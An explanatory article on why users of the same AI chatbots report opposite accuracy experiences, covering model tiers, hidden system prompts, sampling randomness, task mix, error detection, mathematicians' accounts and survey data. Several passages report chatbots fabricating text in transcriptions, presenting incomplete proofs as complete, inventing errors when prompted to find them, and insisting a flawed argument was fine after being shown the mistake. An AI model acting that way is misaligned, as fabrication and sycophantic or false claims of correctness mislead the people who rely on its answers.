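# Why users of the same AI chatbots report opposite experiences of their accuracy

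## The disagreement, and what shapes a user's impression of accuracy

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions, draft documents and write computer code in response to plain-language requests. About a billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and they disagree about how often it is right. Some say the answers are nearly always correct and have changed how they work. Others, often naming the same product, say the answers are wrong so often that they are useless. Academics disagree too. *Why Are We Still So Skeptical About LLMs?* (2025), a post on a Stanford computer science site, is by an enthusiast baffled by academics who call the models unreliable and mock the people who use them.

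These reports can both be true if they describe different models, tasks or conditions, and users rarely know their own conditions well enough to tell whether they conflict. It is also unclear whether users' experiences are bimodal, with many very good reports, many very bad ones and few in between. People with strong views probably post more than people with mild ones, so online argument could look bimodal even if most users are somewhere in the middle. Researchers can use surveys to check how users' views are distributed.

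### How a prompt becomes an answer

Such a chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Before any of that starts, the service selects a model, largely according to the access tier, the level of service a person uses (free, paid, voice, coding agent). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page current in early December 2026, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, get a small model named Luna. Subscribers to Plus, the next plan up, get the larger Sol. Astra, the most capable of the three, is available in the ordinary chat window only on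 Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Plus subscribers can use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, the coding tool. Notebookcheck reported in September that subscribers who had just gained Astra still could not see it in their usual chat window. Voice conversations use a separate line of models, GPT-Live, and Go subscribers get a mini version of it.

A full model name can also cover two systems. In August, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat, while Work and Codex ran a different version. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that a chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol began to reach accounts in late November. OpenAI releases such updates gradually, so two subscribers on the same plan can have different models on the same day. Even a careful reader of OpenAI's documents may not be able to tell which model they have. OpenAI's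 *ChatGPT release notes* put free users on GPT-6 Luna in October, but the help page still had them on GPT-5.6 Luna two months later.

Users may also have different effort settings. "Thinking", in OpenAI's menus, is the reasoning a model produces before it finishes its reply, and more of it takes longer. Plus subscribers can choose Medium or High, but Extra High requires a more expensive plan. OpenAI notes that typing "think harder" in a message doesn't change the setting, though a user might well believe it does. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit may be switched to a different model. Two people using ChatGPT may therefore have different models or effort settings, though many people assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT", as The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* put it.

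What the model receives varies too. The user supplies the prompt, which includes the question, its wording, and any background or files. In Claude's apps, the company also starts every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that does not appear in the chat. Anthropic's *System prompts* makes one version public for each current model, but chats with web search turned on use other versions, which Anthropic does not publish there. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a record of the public texts. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the newest one instructs Claude to keep answers brief and to explain things only in outline unless the user asks for depth. A user who judges an answer by its completeness may mark the chatbot down for that without knowing about the instruction. When Willison questioned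 Claude about a rule missing from the public text, it described further blocks that the software adds for whichever features are on, such as memory, search or file creation.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on a user's past chats, saved details, standing instructions, files and connected email, and the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. The model may therefore receive quite different input from two people who type the same sentence.

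ChatGPT sometimes searches the web without being asked, if the question seems to need current information. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how the software rewrites the question into one or more search queries, using the user's approximate location and stored memories. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants nearby, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The answer then depends on which pages the search returns, and OpenAI cautions that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Without a search, the model has only its training text and whatever the conversation contains.

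The last factor is chance, because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, called sampling. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, the second will still come up about one time in five, and the rest of the answer will build on it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make answers repeatable, but in practice they can still vary.

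Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining differences mainly to server load. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round at each step, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the answers differ from that point on. Differences between the same model's answers to the same prompt are called run-to-run variation.

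### The noticed error rate

Two people using the same model with the same settings and equally good prompts could still form opposite impressions of its accuracy. Each person judges the chatbot from the answers to their own questions, and catches only some of the mistakes in those answers.

The questions users ask affect their impression of accuracy because a model can do some hard tasks well and some apparently similar or easier ones badly. Writers on AI often call this uneven capability the "jagged frontier". According to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AI achieved gold-medal results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but failed at some seemingly simple tasks. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* gives counting objects and reasoning about physical space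 as examples of these simple tasks. Such examples go out of date quickly as models improve, but the difficulty of predicting errors lasts longer because what a person finds hard is a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced that it often takes human expertise to work out what AI can and can't do.

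A person's task mix is the shares of different kinds of task that they bring to the model. Their detection rate is the share of the model's errors that they notice. The noticed error rate, the share of answers that a user finds to be wrong, then follows from a sum over kinds of task:

noticed error rate = Σ (share of tasks × error rate × detection rate)

The error rate a person notices can be calculated by multiplying three numbers for each kind of task and adding up the results. The numbers are the task's share of the person's use, the model's error rate on it, and the fraction of those errors the person catches. Leaving out the last number gives the true error rate on that person's tasks, which the person usually has no way of knowing.

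Suppose two people use the same model, which errs on 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. User A brings 80% easy tasks and notices 20% of the errors. The true error rate on A's tasks is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%, so A notices about 1.9 errors per hundred answers. User B brings only 20% easy tasks and notices 90% of the errors. The true error rate on B's tasks is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 40% = 32.4%, so B notices about 29.2 errors per hundred answers. The table also gives the two combinations in between.

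| | A's tasks (80% easy) | B's tasks (20% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 9.6% | 32.4% |
| Noticed by someone who catches 20% of errors | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Noticed by someone who catches 90% of errors | 8.6% | 29.2% |

The gap between A and B is about fifteenfold, the product of a factor of 3.4 from task mix and a factor of 4.5 from checking. Both differences are plausible. For example, A might use the chatbot to reword emails, while B asks it questions in a specialist field that B knows well.

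The gap splits this neatly only because each user in the example catches easy and hard errors at the same rate, which real users may not do. If A and B both caught 90% of the errors on easy tasks but only 20% on hard ones, A would notice an error rate of 3.0% and B one of 6.8%. The difference in task mix would be the same as before, but B's rate would be only a little more than twice A's, because B's many extra errors would be the kind both users usually miss.

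Two users can also have very different experiences without the whole population splitting into two camps. If task mix and detection rate vary smoothly across the population, the distribution of noticed error rates could be wide and still have a single peak. A second peak requires another cause, such as clusters of people with similar work and habits, or disappointed users leaving while satisfied ones stay.

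### Five candidate explanations

Differences in product, wording, tasks and checking, as well as chance, might explain why one user notices a much higher rate of errors than another. Each affects a particular part of the calculation of that rate.

A different product changes the error rates, perhaps on every kind of task. It can also change the detection rate, since answers with links to their sources are easier to check. But a better model does not necessarily make users' experiences more alike. If the invented model's error rate on hard tasks fell by half, to 20%, A's rate of noticed errors would drop from 1.9% to 1.1% and B's from 29.2% to 14.8%. B would notice about half as many errors as before, but still about thirteen times as many as A.

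How a user words questions also affects the error rate, but only for that user. Leaving out a decisive fact can turn an easy task into one that no model could get right except by luck. On this explanation, the users who complain and the users who praise are giving the same model the same kind of task, but differ in how skillfully they ask.

Even when the underlying error rates are the same, people's results vary by chance, and they vary more when people have seen fewer answers. Suppose many people each give the invented model, with its 40% error rate, ten hard tasks and catch every mistake. They will see four errors on average. If the errors are independent, about one person in twenty will see at most one, and about one in twenty will see seven or more. After two hundred such tasks, roughly 95% of these people would have seen error rates between 33% and 47%. So luck can easily divide first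 impressions, but it is a weak explanation for a disagreement between two people who have both used a chatbot daily for a year, unless one of them formed an opinion during a bad first week and never revised it.

Tasks change the shares, the first term in the sum. When users disagree because their tasks differ, each is right about their own experience, though they may misjudge how far it applies to other people's work.

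People who check a chatbot's answers notice more of its errors, so if two people receive identical answers, the more careful one will report a less accurate chatbot. Some errors are obvious without deliberate checking, such as code that fails to run, whereas a wrong date in a summary may never be noticed. A user who notices few errors may therefore have received correct answers or not checked them, and we can't tell which from the user's report alone.

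People don't agree on what an error is, although all of the above assumes they do. *What Does It Mean to 'use' Generative AI?*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, distinguishes "veracity finders", who care above all whether a statement is true, from people who treat truth as one ingredient among several in producing ideas. If both read a paragraph containing an invented quotation, the veracity finder will see fabricated evidence, while the other reader may find a useful angle and not mind much about the quotation. Users also disagree about whether an omission is an error, and whether a correct answer that is too vague to act on is one. Some will reject a right answer because it contradicts what they believed, and the sum has no term for this kind of false alarm.

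## Personal accounts that contradict each other

Two accounts of a chatbot are incompatible if they cannot both be true of the same model doing the same task under the same conditions. To check this, we need to know what each person asked for, which model and settings they used, what input the model received, and what each person counted as a mistake.

The number of tries also matters, because a model can get the same task right once and wrong the next time. Accounts can conflict only if they make claims about frequency, such as "it's wrong every time" and "it's nearly always right", and a few tries can't support either claim. If a model does a task correctly half of the time, about a quarter of the people who try it three times will see only correct answers or only wrong ones, and may conclude that it always succeeds or always fails.

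### Near-identical requests

In June 2025 the technology blogger Terence Eden complained to a friend about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Eden found them wrong every time, sometimes obviously, sometimes subtly. The friend, who had a fairly senior job on Google's Gemini models, used them constantly to look up technical terms and hardware specifications and found them helpful. When Eden sent screenshots of errors, the friend replied, "We are seeing the opposite." Both could be right, since they had made different searches and neither gave a count of good and bad answers.

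At the friend's prompting, Eden then asked Gemini to transcribe a scan of an old newspaper clipping. The article described infant-school children "enjoying stretching their imaginations" before Halloween. In Gemini's version they were "engaged in trying out all sorts of imaginations", and it turned a remark about strange spirits into a quotation that nobody in the article had said. ChatGPT invented sentences too. Eden found half a dozen mistakes in about 300 words, and probably spent more time correcting the text than the chatbot had saved. Tesseract, an older program that only recognises text, did far better.

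Several of Eden's readers tried transcribing the clipping with chatbots and got different results. One ran it through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and all three transcribed it perfectly the first time. Another got a perfect transcription from Gemini.

These readers gave the chatbots the same task as Eden, and anyone who can read the clipping can check the answers. But at least some of them used the short extracts that Eden had published, whereas Eden had uploaded a scan of the whole article, about 2,400 pixels wide and six columns across. Simon Willison, the programmer who tracks Claude's system prompts, asked Eden about the image size and the model. Willison had once used a service that shrank a very long image until the text was illegible, and the model made up the words.

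The size of a scan could matter because shrinking it leaves fewer pixels for each character. Each of Eden's columns was about 400 pixels wide, and a line of newsprint has perhaps 30 characters, which leaves about 13 pixels per character. Halving the width of the scan would leave fewer than seven. An extract from one column might be small enough not to be shrunk. Nobody established whether Eden's scan was shrunk, or whether everyone was using the same version of each model.

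Chance could also account for the difference. Gemini failed for Eden and succeeded for at least two readers. If it failed on this clipping one time in three, three tries would produce exactly one failure 44% of the time. But the results would also look like this if Gemini always failed on the full scan and never on an extract. To find out which is true, someone would have to run both images through the same model many times.

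In March 2026, a post on the blog of the consultant John D. Cook described two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question. They wanted to know if they could make a model reason for longer when using OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its models. ChatGPT told one of them that this was impossible and the other that it was possible through a newer interface called the Responses API. If the two questions meant the same thing, at least one answer was wrong. The wording, personal instructions and past conversations may all have differed, so we can't tell from the story which of them mattered.

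Neither answer looked wrong by itself. The colleague who was told "no" might have accepted that answer and never counted it as an error. They discovered the problem only because they compared answers, which most users have no reason to do.

One person can also have both experiences. In January 2026 the set theorist Asaf Karagila, in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, described asking the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 to find the mistake in an "incorrect proof". The proof came from a paper by Karagila and two colleagues that a journal had accepted. ChatGPT proposed a mistake. When Karagila explained why it was not one, ChatGPT agreed and proposed a subtler one, and this went on until Karagila reached the usage limit. On another day, Karagila asked in a new chat for an analysis of the proof, without suggesting that it was wrong, and ChatGPT answered that the proof seemed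 to hold up.

If two people had made these requests, one would have reported that ChatGPT invents errors and the other that it is a passable reviewer. The leading question is a likely cause, but Karagila seems to have tried each approach only once, so chance might have contributed. Gemini's answers also varied by mode. In "thinking" mode it called the proof probably correct, while in "Pro" mode it reported a mistake in a Lemma 3.2 that the paper does not contain.

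### Hamkins, Tao and other mathematicians

Mathematicians are unusually well placed to recognise a wrong answer, but they have disagreed about AI as sharply as anyone. Joel David Hamkins works on set theory and the philosophy of mathematics at the University of Notre Dame. In an interview at the end of December 2025, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, Hamkins put the help received from AI in mathematics at "basically zero". Hamkins had tried several systems, including paid models, and typically got mathematically incorrect arguments. When told exactly where the error was, the chatbot would reply that the argument was fine.

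Other people had similar trouble in the same field at that time. In *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) asked Gemini about a strengthened version of Cantor's theorem, the result that every set has more subsets than members. Pruss wanted to know whether it could be proved without the axiom of choice, a standard but optional assumption in set theory. Gemini began a proof by contradiction and got several steps right, but then stated a contradiction it had not derived and presented the proof as complete.

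Hamkins was surprised that some highly respected mathematicians were reporting the opposite. One of them was Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". By March 2026, he thought that AI "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Terence Tao* (2026), a profile on OpenAI's website.

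Tao used AI to search the literature, write code, draw charts, run calculations and quickly find out whether an approach was worth pursuing, but found it less helpful as a source of deep original ideas. Hamkins called AI "amazingly powerful" for programming in the same interview in which he dismissed it for mathematics, so the two seem to agree about code. Hamkins's "zero" applies to mathematical arguments, while Tao mostly listed other kinds of tasks.

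But some of the enthusiasts did use chatbots for proofs. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then also at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open since 1983, which was whether Yurii Nesterov's widely used method for finding the minimum of a function always settles on an answer. Ryu told Quanta that ChatGPT "kept giving me incorrect proofs", much the same complaint that Hamkins had made. But Ryu noticed that the steps before each error were often correct and sometimes useful, so Ryu put those steps into a new prompt and tried again. After about 12 hours of work over three days, Ryu had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later had a proof for Nesterov's method itself.

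Ryu and Hamkins may have had similar error rates, and both noticed the errors, but they reached opposite verdicts. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, suggested in the same article that mathematicians differ in how much error they will tolerate. Some give up on a model because everything it produces is "kind of wrong", while others, including Schmitt, put up with the bad ideas to get the good ones. A user's opinion therefore depends on how much trouble errors cause as well as how often they appear. Ryu lost the time it took to find the flaw in a false proof, but a correct step could save days. Someone who wanted a finished proof would have gained nothing from the same answer.

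The mathematicians did not all have the same tools either. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues received a proof that Vakil called elegant and correct, and they could follow it line by line. They worked with people at Google DeepMind and used two systems built on Gemini, one of which was not available to the public. These accounts therefore involve different problems, products and standards of success, and each is compatible with Hamkins's.

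AI's mathematical record has changed greatly since that interview. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. By September, AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions", according to Litt's *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). In October OpenAI released a result in Hamkins's field, showing that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. In November the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with Claude.

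None of this shows that Hamkins's report was false, because Hamkins was describing how the models available in 2025 answered Hamkins's own questions, and the new results come from newer models solving other problems. The new results do count against an explanation Hamkins offered for those answers. Hamkins argued that chatbots are designed to produce text that looks like a proof, and doubted that such systems could provide genuine mathematical insight. That general doubt is much harder to maintain now.

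Mathematicians' accounts still differed after the models improved. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (August 2026) judged frontier models "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks", citing, for example, their encyclopedic knowledge of the field. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (August 2026) estimated that LLMs were speeding up Pixton's research by no more than about 15%. Pixton found them good at writing code, finding papers and catching simple oversights, but poor at explaining mathematics and of little use for solving the hard problems Pixton cared about.

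Much of this difference is about usefulness rather than accuracy. Coding and literature searches had never taken up much of Pixton's time. If a chatbot did a tenth of someone's work instantly and without error, that person would finish the whole job only about 11% faster. Pixton also often works on open-ended problems, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and thinks that models have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a definite statement.

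### Errors where a right answer would help

In early 2025, AI safety researcher Abram Demski described a pattern that may explain many of the negative accounts. After persistent attempts to use LLMs for research, Demski wrote in an online forum comment that their rate of hallucination, the confident invention of false information, "seems to go to 100% almost whenever an accurate result would be useful". Demski found them adequate on established mathematics, but not at applying the ideas to new examples.

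A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* had noticed much the same thing. Chatbots' arguments tended to be correct on standard topics and "subtly wrong at the cutting edge". Every model the mathematician asked made the same mistake of assuming that a theory about ordinary categories, a type of mathematical structure, also holds for certain infinite-dimensional ones, so the error is unlikely to be due to chance.

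Researchers already know the standard material in their field, so they need help mainly with questions that few people have written about. Models have less training data on these questions and probably make more mistakes on them. Suppose a researcher asks a model a hundred questions. Ninety have answers that the researcher knows or could easily find, and the model gets 2% of those wrong. The other ten are new, and the model gets 80% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 9.8%, so the researcher could truthfully report that it is right nine times out of ten, or that it is wrong four times out of five on the questions where they needed help.

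Demski did not conclude that satisfied users were deluded, and had spoken to one who plausibly claimed a tenfold gain in productivity when explaining technical ideas about AI safety. This person had written a long document listing common misunderstandings and the best reply to each. When an email arrived, they gave Claude the email and the document and asked for a short, polite reply. The difficult thinking was already in the document, and they could easily tell whether the reply was faithful to it. Demski accepted that LLMs had excellent uses of this kind, but saw little overlap with Demski's own work.

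### What a single story can establish

A well-documented story can prove that something is possible. Eden's clipping shows that Gemini and ChatGPT sometimes invented text when they transcribed a scan, and Ryu's proof shows that ChatGPT could help an expert solve an open problem. To know how often either happens, we would need to know about all the attempts, including the unremarkable ones.

Tao and three colleagues did publish a full count of their results when they tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini to write and improve programs, on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. Tao nevertheless described AI's achievements in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Pixton agreed that the famous examples obscure a low success rate on problems that people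 have reason to think are hard. Reports of failures are also selective, since few people write a blog post about a chatbot that answered a simple question correctly.

Stories also leave out how much of the work a person did. Hamkins suspected that the ideas in the success stories might have come from the mathematicians. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI companies and other entrants a week to solve ten research questions with their models. The models solved more than half. But Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* pointed out that outsiders could not always see the full conversations with the chatbots, and that several of the companies had mathematicians on staff. Without seeing the prompts, a reader cannot separate the model's contribution from the mathematicians'.

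A short quotation can place the same person in either camp. *AI usage* (Heiss, 2026) describes LLMs as "helpful tools for some things" and "awful and useless tools for other things". Someone collecting opinions could quote half of that sentence to support either side.

### How each camp explains the other

Enthusiasts often say that critics use chatbots badly or gave up too soon. A 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, built on this idea to argue that opinions about AI should fall into two clusters. In its example, one person hears big claims about ChatGPT and tests it with harder and harder questions on a subject they know. When it eventually gets a detail wrong, they decide it is a toy and stop using it. Another person uses a chatbot at work and gradually learns what it does well and how to ask. The better answers encourage them to practise more. They also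 get better at spotting errors, which they forgive because the overall benefit is large. The first group's opinion falls while the second group's rises, and the gap widens as the models improve.

According to this argument, disappointed users leaving early could cause a second peak. The argument explains the critics in this section less well, because Hamkins had paid for models, Demski had kept trying, and Pixton was using LLMs fairly often. Poor prompting is also unlikely to explain Eden's bad transcription, since one reader reported success with the same text after giving Claude only a short prompt.

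Another difficulty with the argument is that people who get good results tend to carry on, so experienced users would be more satisfied than beginners even if practice taught them nothing. The cause is also rarely clear in stories of improvement. One reader of Cook's blog spent a week getting contradictory instructions from ChatGPT and another chatbot while updating a website, then gave the other chatbot a full page of precise requirements and finished in a couple of hours. The requirements may have made the difference, but the reader had also stopped using ChatGPT and had a week's more experience of the problem.

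Critics explain the difference by saying that enthusiasts don't check the answers or don't care if they are wrong. Eden had noticed that AI seemed less competent the more Eden knew about a subject, and wondered if people who lack that knowledge can't see the errors. Some of Eden's readers were harsher, including one who thought that managers were keen on AI because they were used to delegating to experts and couldn't tell an expert's work from AI's. Hamkins described how good presentation can make even the person who wrote an argument less critical of it. As an undergraduate, Hamkins began typesetting homework with software that made it look like a published book, and then overlooked elementary mistakes in it because mathematics that looked like that was usually right.

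Some enthusiasts do check. Ryu went through ChatGPT's proofs to find the correct parts. Idrissi (2026) uses LLMs a great deal in mathematical research. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* describes how Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically. The readers who transcribed Eden's clipping could compare the result with the picture. People may also have good reasons not to care about some errors. One of Eden's readers pointed out that meeting minutes that are 90% accurate are usually good enough, unless they are later used in a court case.

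Researchers can test both explanations. If the critics' prompts are the problem, the chatbot should answer their questions much better once a skilled user rewrites them. If the enthusiasts are missing errors, their opinion of the chatbot should fall when someone grades its answers for them.

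## Surveys: does opinion form two groups?

If users' opinions form two groups, a graph of them will have two peaks with a valley between. Pollsters can check for this pattern by asking a random sample of people the same question, including people who would never post about a chatbot.

### What ordinary users answer

In a January 2025 survey for Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, the polling firm SSRS asked 500 American adults who used LLMs how satisfied they were "with the overall performance of LLMs as you use them". Four-fifths of them used only free versions. According to the resulting report, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), 25% were very satisfied, 50% somewhat satisfied, 11% not too satisfied and 4% not at all satisfied, while 9% didn't know.

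These answers have one peak, at "somewhat satisfied". A second peak among unhappy users would require more people to choose "not at all" than "not too", and a sample of 500 is very unlikely to have missed that by chance. The same people were a little less satisfied with accuracy, but their answers were distributed similarly: 20% were very satisfied, 49% somewhat, 16% not too and 5% not at all.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported that 74% of women were satisfied with LLMs' accuracy, compared with 65% of men. If about half the sample were women, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the tasks people used LLMs for might explain it, since men more often researched new subjects and women more often planned trips and social gatherings. Women were also more likely to think the models were a lot smarter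 than they themselves were (30% against 20%), which might make a person slower to question an answer.

The gap was much larger between people who regularly held spoken conversations with an LLM and people who never did. In the first group, 75% were satisfied with accuracy, compared with 56% in the second. This may mostly be a difference between heavy and light users, since 84% of the first group used LLMs at least several times a week, compared with 33% of the second.

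The centre also asked 261 people, about half the sample, whether they had ever made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from an LLM. Of these, 3% said this had happened a lot, 8% said sometimes, 13% said "not very often" and 68% said no. The centre's summary says 23% had done so at least sometimes, which overstates the result by including those who answered "not very often". However, people can only report the mistakes they discovered.

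Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked about something closer to the noticed error rate. In August 2025 it surveyed 5,153 adults, a quarter of whom got news from chatbots at least occasionally. Its report, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, shows how often these users came across news there that they thought was inaccurate. Of these users, 16% said often or extremely often, about a third said sometimes, 22% said rarely or never, and 29% weren't sure.

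The middle answer, "sometimes", was again the most common, but it could mean one story in five or one in fifty. Many users also doubted their ability to judge accuracy. A third found it difficult to tell what was true, and another 42% couldn't say whether it was difficult or easy. Among users under 30, 59% saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and older. Younger people may notice more errors, or they may just read more chatbot news and so have more chances to find one.

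In October 2025, Pew asked 5,111 adults to rate the accuracy of each source they got health information from, even rarely (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*). About four in ten got health information from chatbots. Healthcare Dive reported that 18% of these chatbot users called the information extremely or very accurate and 23% called it not too or not at all accurate. Most chose "somewhat accurate". By comparison, 65% of people who got health information from doctors and other health care providers rated it highly accurate, as did 7% of those who got it from social media.

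The health survey also contained two groups with very different views. Of the people who often used chatbots for health information, 45% rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used them sometimes or rarely. The frequent users had little effect on the overall result because they were only 7% of all adults, while the occasional users were about a third.

Answers to two newer Pew questions also had a single peak. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 2,605 chatbot users how much they enjoyed using them. From most to least enjoyment, the shares were 11% ("a great deal"), 25%, 38%, 20% and 5% ("not at all"). In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,306 people who used chatbots for health reasons how helpful the information was. Of these, 12% found it extremely helpful, 34% very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, 4% not too helpful and 1% not at all helpful.

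In June, 46% of users found the information very or extremely helpful, but only 18% had called it very or extremely accurate the previous October. Some of this gap may be because Pew chose the two groups of users differently and the chatbots changed between the surveys. But the same person could easily rate an answer higher for helpfulness than for accuracy. For example, an answer can be very useful for preparing questions for a doctor even if the person wouldn't rely on every detail.

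### Software developers

Software developers came closer to forming two camps. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of them every year. In its *Developer Survey 2025*, 33,244 people rated how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools", and 33,230 rated how well their tools handled complex tasks. The survey also asked 12,823 people whether AI agents, which carry out longer jobs with little supervision, had improved the quality of their code. In the *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,428 people said how favourable they were towards using AI tools.

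| Stack Overflow question | Most positive | Positive | Middle | Negative | Most negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in accuracy, 2025 | 3% | 30% | about 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Handling of complex tasks, 2025 | 4% | 25% | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Agents improved code quality, 2025 | 12% | 25% | 32% | 17% | 13% |
| Favourable to AI tools, 2026 | 32% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 7% |

The published answers on trust add up to 78%, and the table is based on the assumption that everyone else chose a neutral option. If so, slightly fewer people chose the neutral option than chose the options on either side of it. The dip in the middle was larger for complex tasks, and with more than 33,000 answers, that dip can't be due to chance.

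Experience doesn't explain the split over complex tasks, because the valley appears among both newer and veteran developers. The three middle columns are 28%, 13% and 24% for developers with one to five years of experience, and 24%, 15% and 22% for those with more than ten years.

The word "complex" may be part of the reason, since each developer could think of different tasks. The answer options may also have contributed. The most common frustration in the survey, reported by 66% of developers, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite". One person might call a tool that produces such solutions "good, but not great" and another might call it "bad", but few would call it "neither good or bad". On a question about code quality that let people agree, disagree or stay neutral, the largest group was neutral. This comparison is imperfect because only people who used agents answered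 that question, and they probably liked AI more than other developers did.

By 2026 most developers viewed AI tools favourably, and their responses showed no second peak at the negative end. It is less clear whether they trusted the tools more than before. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the share who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that the share who trusted it fell from 43% to 33%. Stack Overflow then announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

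But it had changed the question. The new 87% includes the 16% who trusted AI only for low-risk work, some of whom would surely have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. It also includes the 48% who said they trusted AI when they could easily verify the output, which was the most popular answer. A developer who gives that answer might praise AI after one task and complain about it after the next, without any change of opinion.

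These developers were not a random sample either. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Some developers now ask a chatbot the questions they used to look up on the site. If the keenest AI users visit less, the survey will underrepresent them, and developers may view AI more positively overall than its results show.

### Testing for two peaks

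A graph with one peak doesn't prove that there is only one group. Suppose users score chatbots from 0 to 100. Half are enthusiasts, whose scores average 70, and half are critics, whose scores average 50. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12, which means about two-thirds of the group give scores within 12 points of its average. A graph of all the scores would still have only one peak.

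The combined scores of these two distinct groups have only one peak, at 60. Two equal-sized, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation produce two peaks only if their averages differ by more than two standard deviations, which here is 24 points.

The rule follows from the shape of the combined curve halfway between the two averages. Call the standard deviation σ and the distance from the halfway point to each average d. The curvature at the halfway point then has the same sign as

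d²/σ² − 1

When this is negative, the curve has a peak at the halfway point, and when it is positive, the curve has a dip there. The sign changes when d equals σ, which puts the averages 2σ apart.

Human height is a well-known example. Men are taller than women on average, but *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) showed that the difference is too small, compared with the spread within each sex, to give the combined heights two peaks.

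If the critics' average were 40 instead of 50, the groups would be 2.5 standard deviations apart and the graph would have two peaks. Even then, the dip between them would be only about 13% lower than the peaks, and a survey of a few hundred people could easily fail to show it. A much smaller group, like Pew's frequent users, has to be even further from the larger one to form its own peak.

Statisticians can use the dip test, which John and Pamela Hartigan published in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985), to decide whether a valley is more than chance. The test uses a curve that shows the share of people who gave each score or a lower one. If the scores have one peak, this curve gets steeper until it reaches the peak and flatter afterwards. If they have two, it steepens and flattens twice. The dip is the largest vertical gap between this curve and the closest curve that a one-peaked distribution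 could have.

A computer then draws many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution. This comparison is demanding because such samples often have bumps that look like peaks. If fewer than 5% of them have a dip at least as large as the one in the survey scores, researchers usually conclude that the scores have more than one peak. A smaller dip doesn't prove that there is only one peak, especially if few people took part.

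The dip test needs scores on a fine scale, and the Elon, Pew and Stack Overflow questions offered only a few answers. When everyone has to choose one of four answers, nobody can fall in between, so in a large sample the test will count the gaps as valleys whatever people think. A pollster could get better data by asking people how many of the last twenty answers they got from a chatbot were wrong, although many would have trouble remembering.

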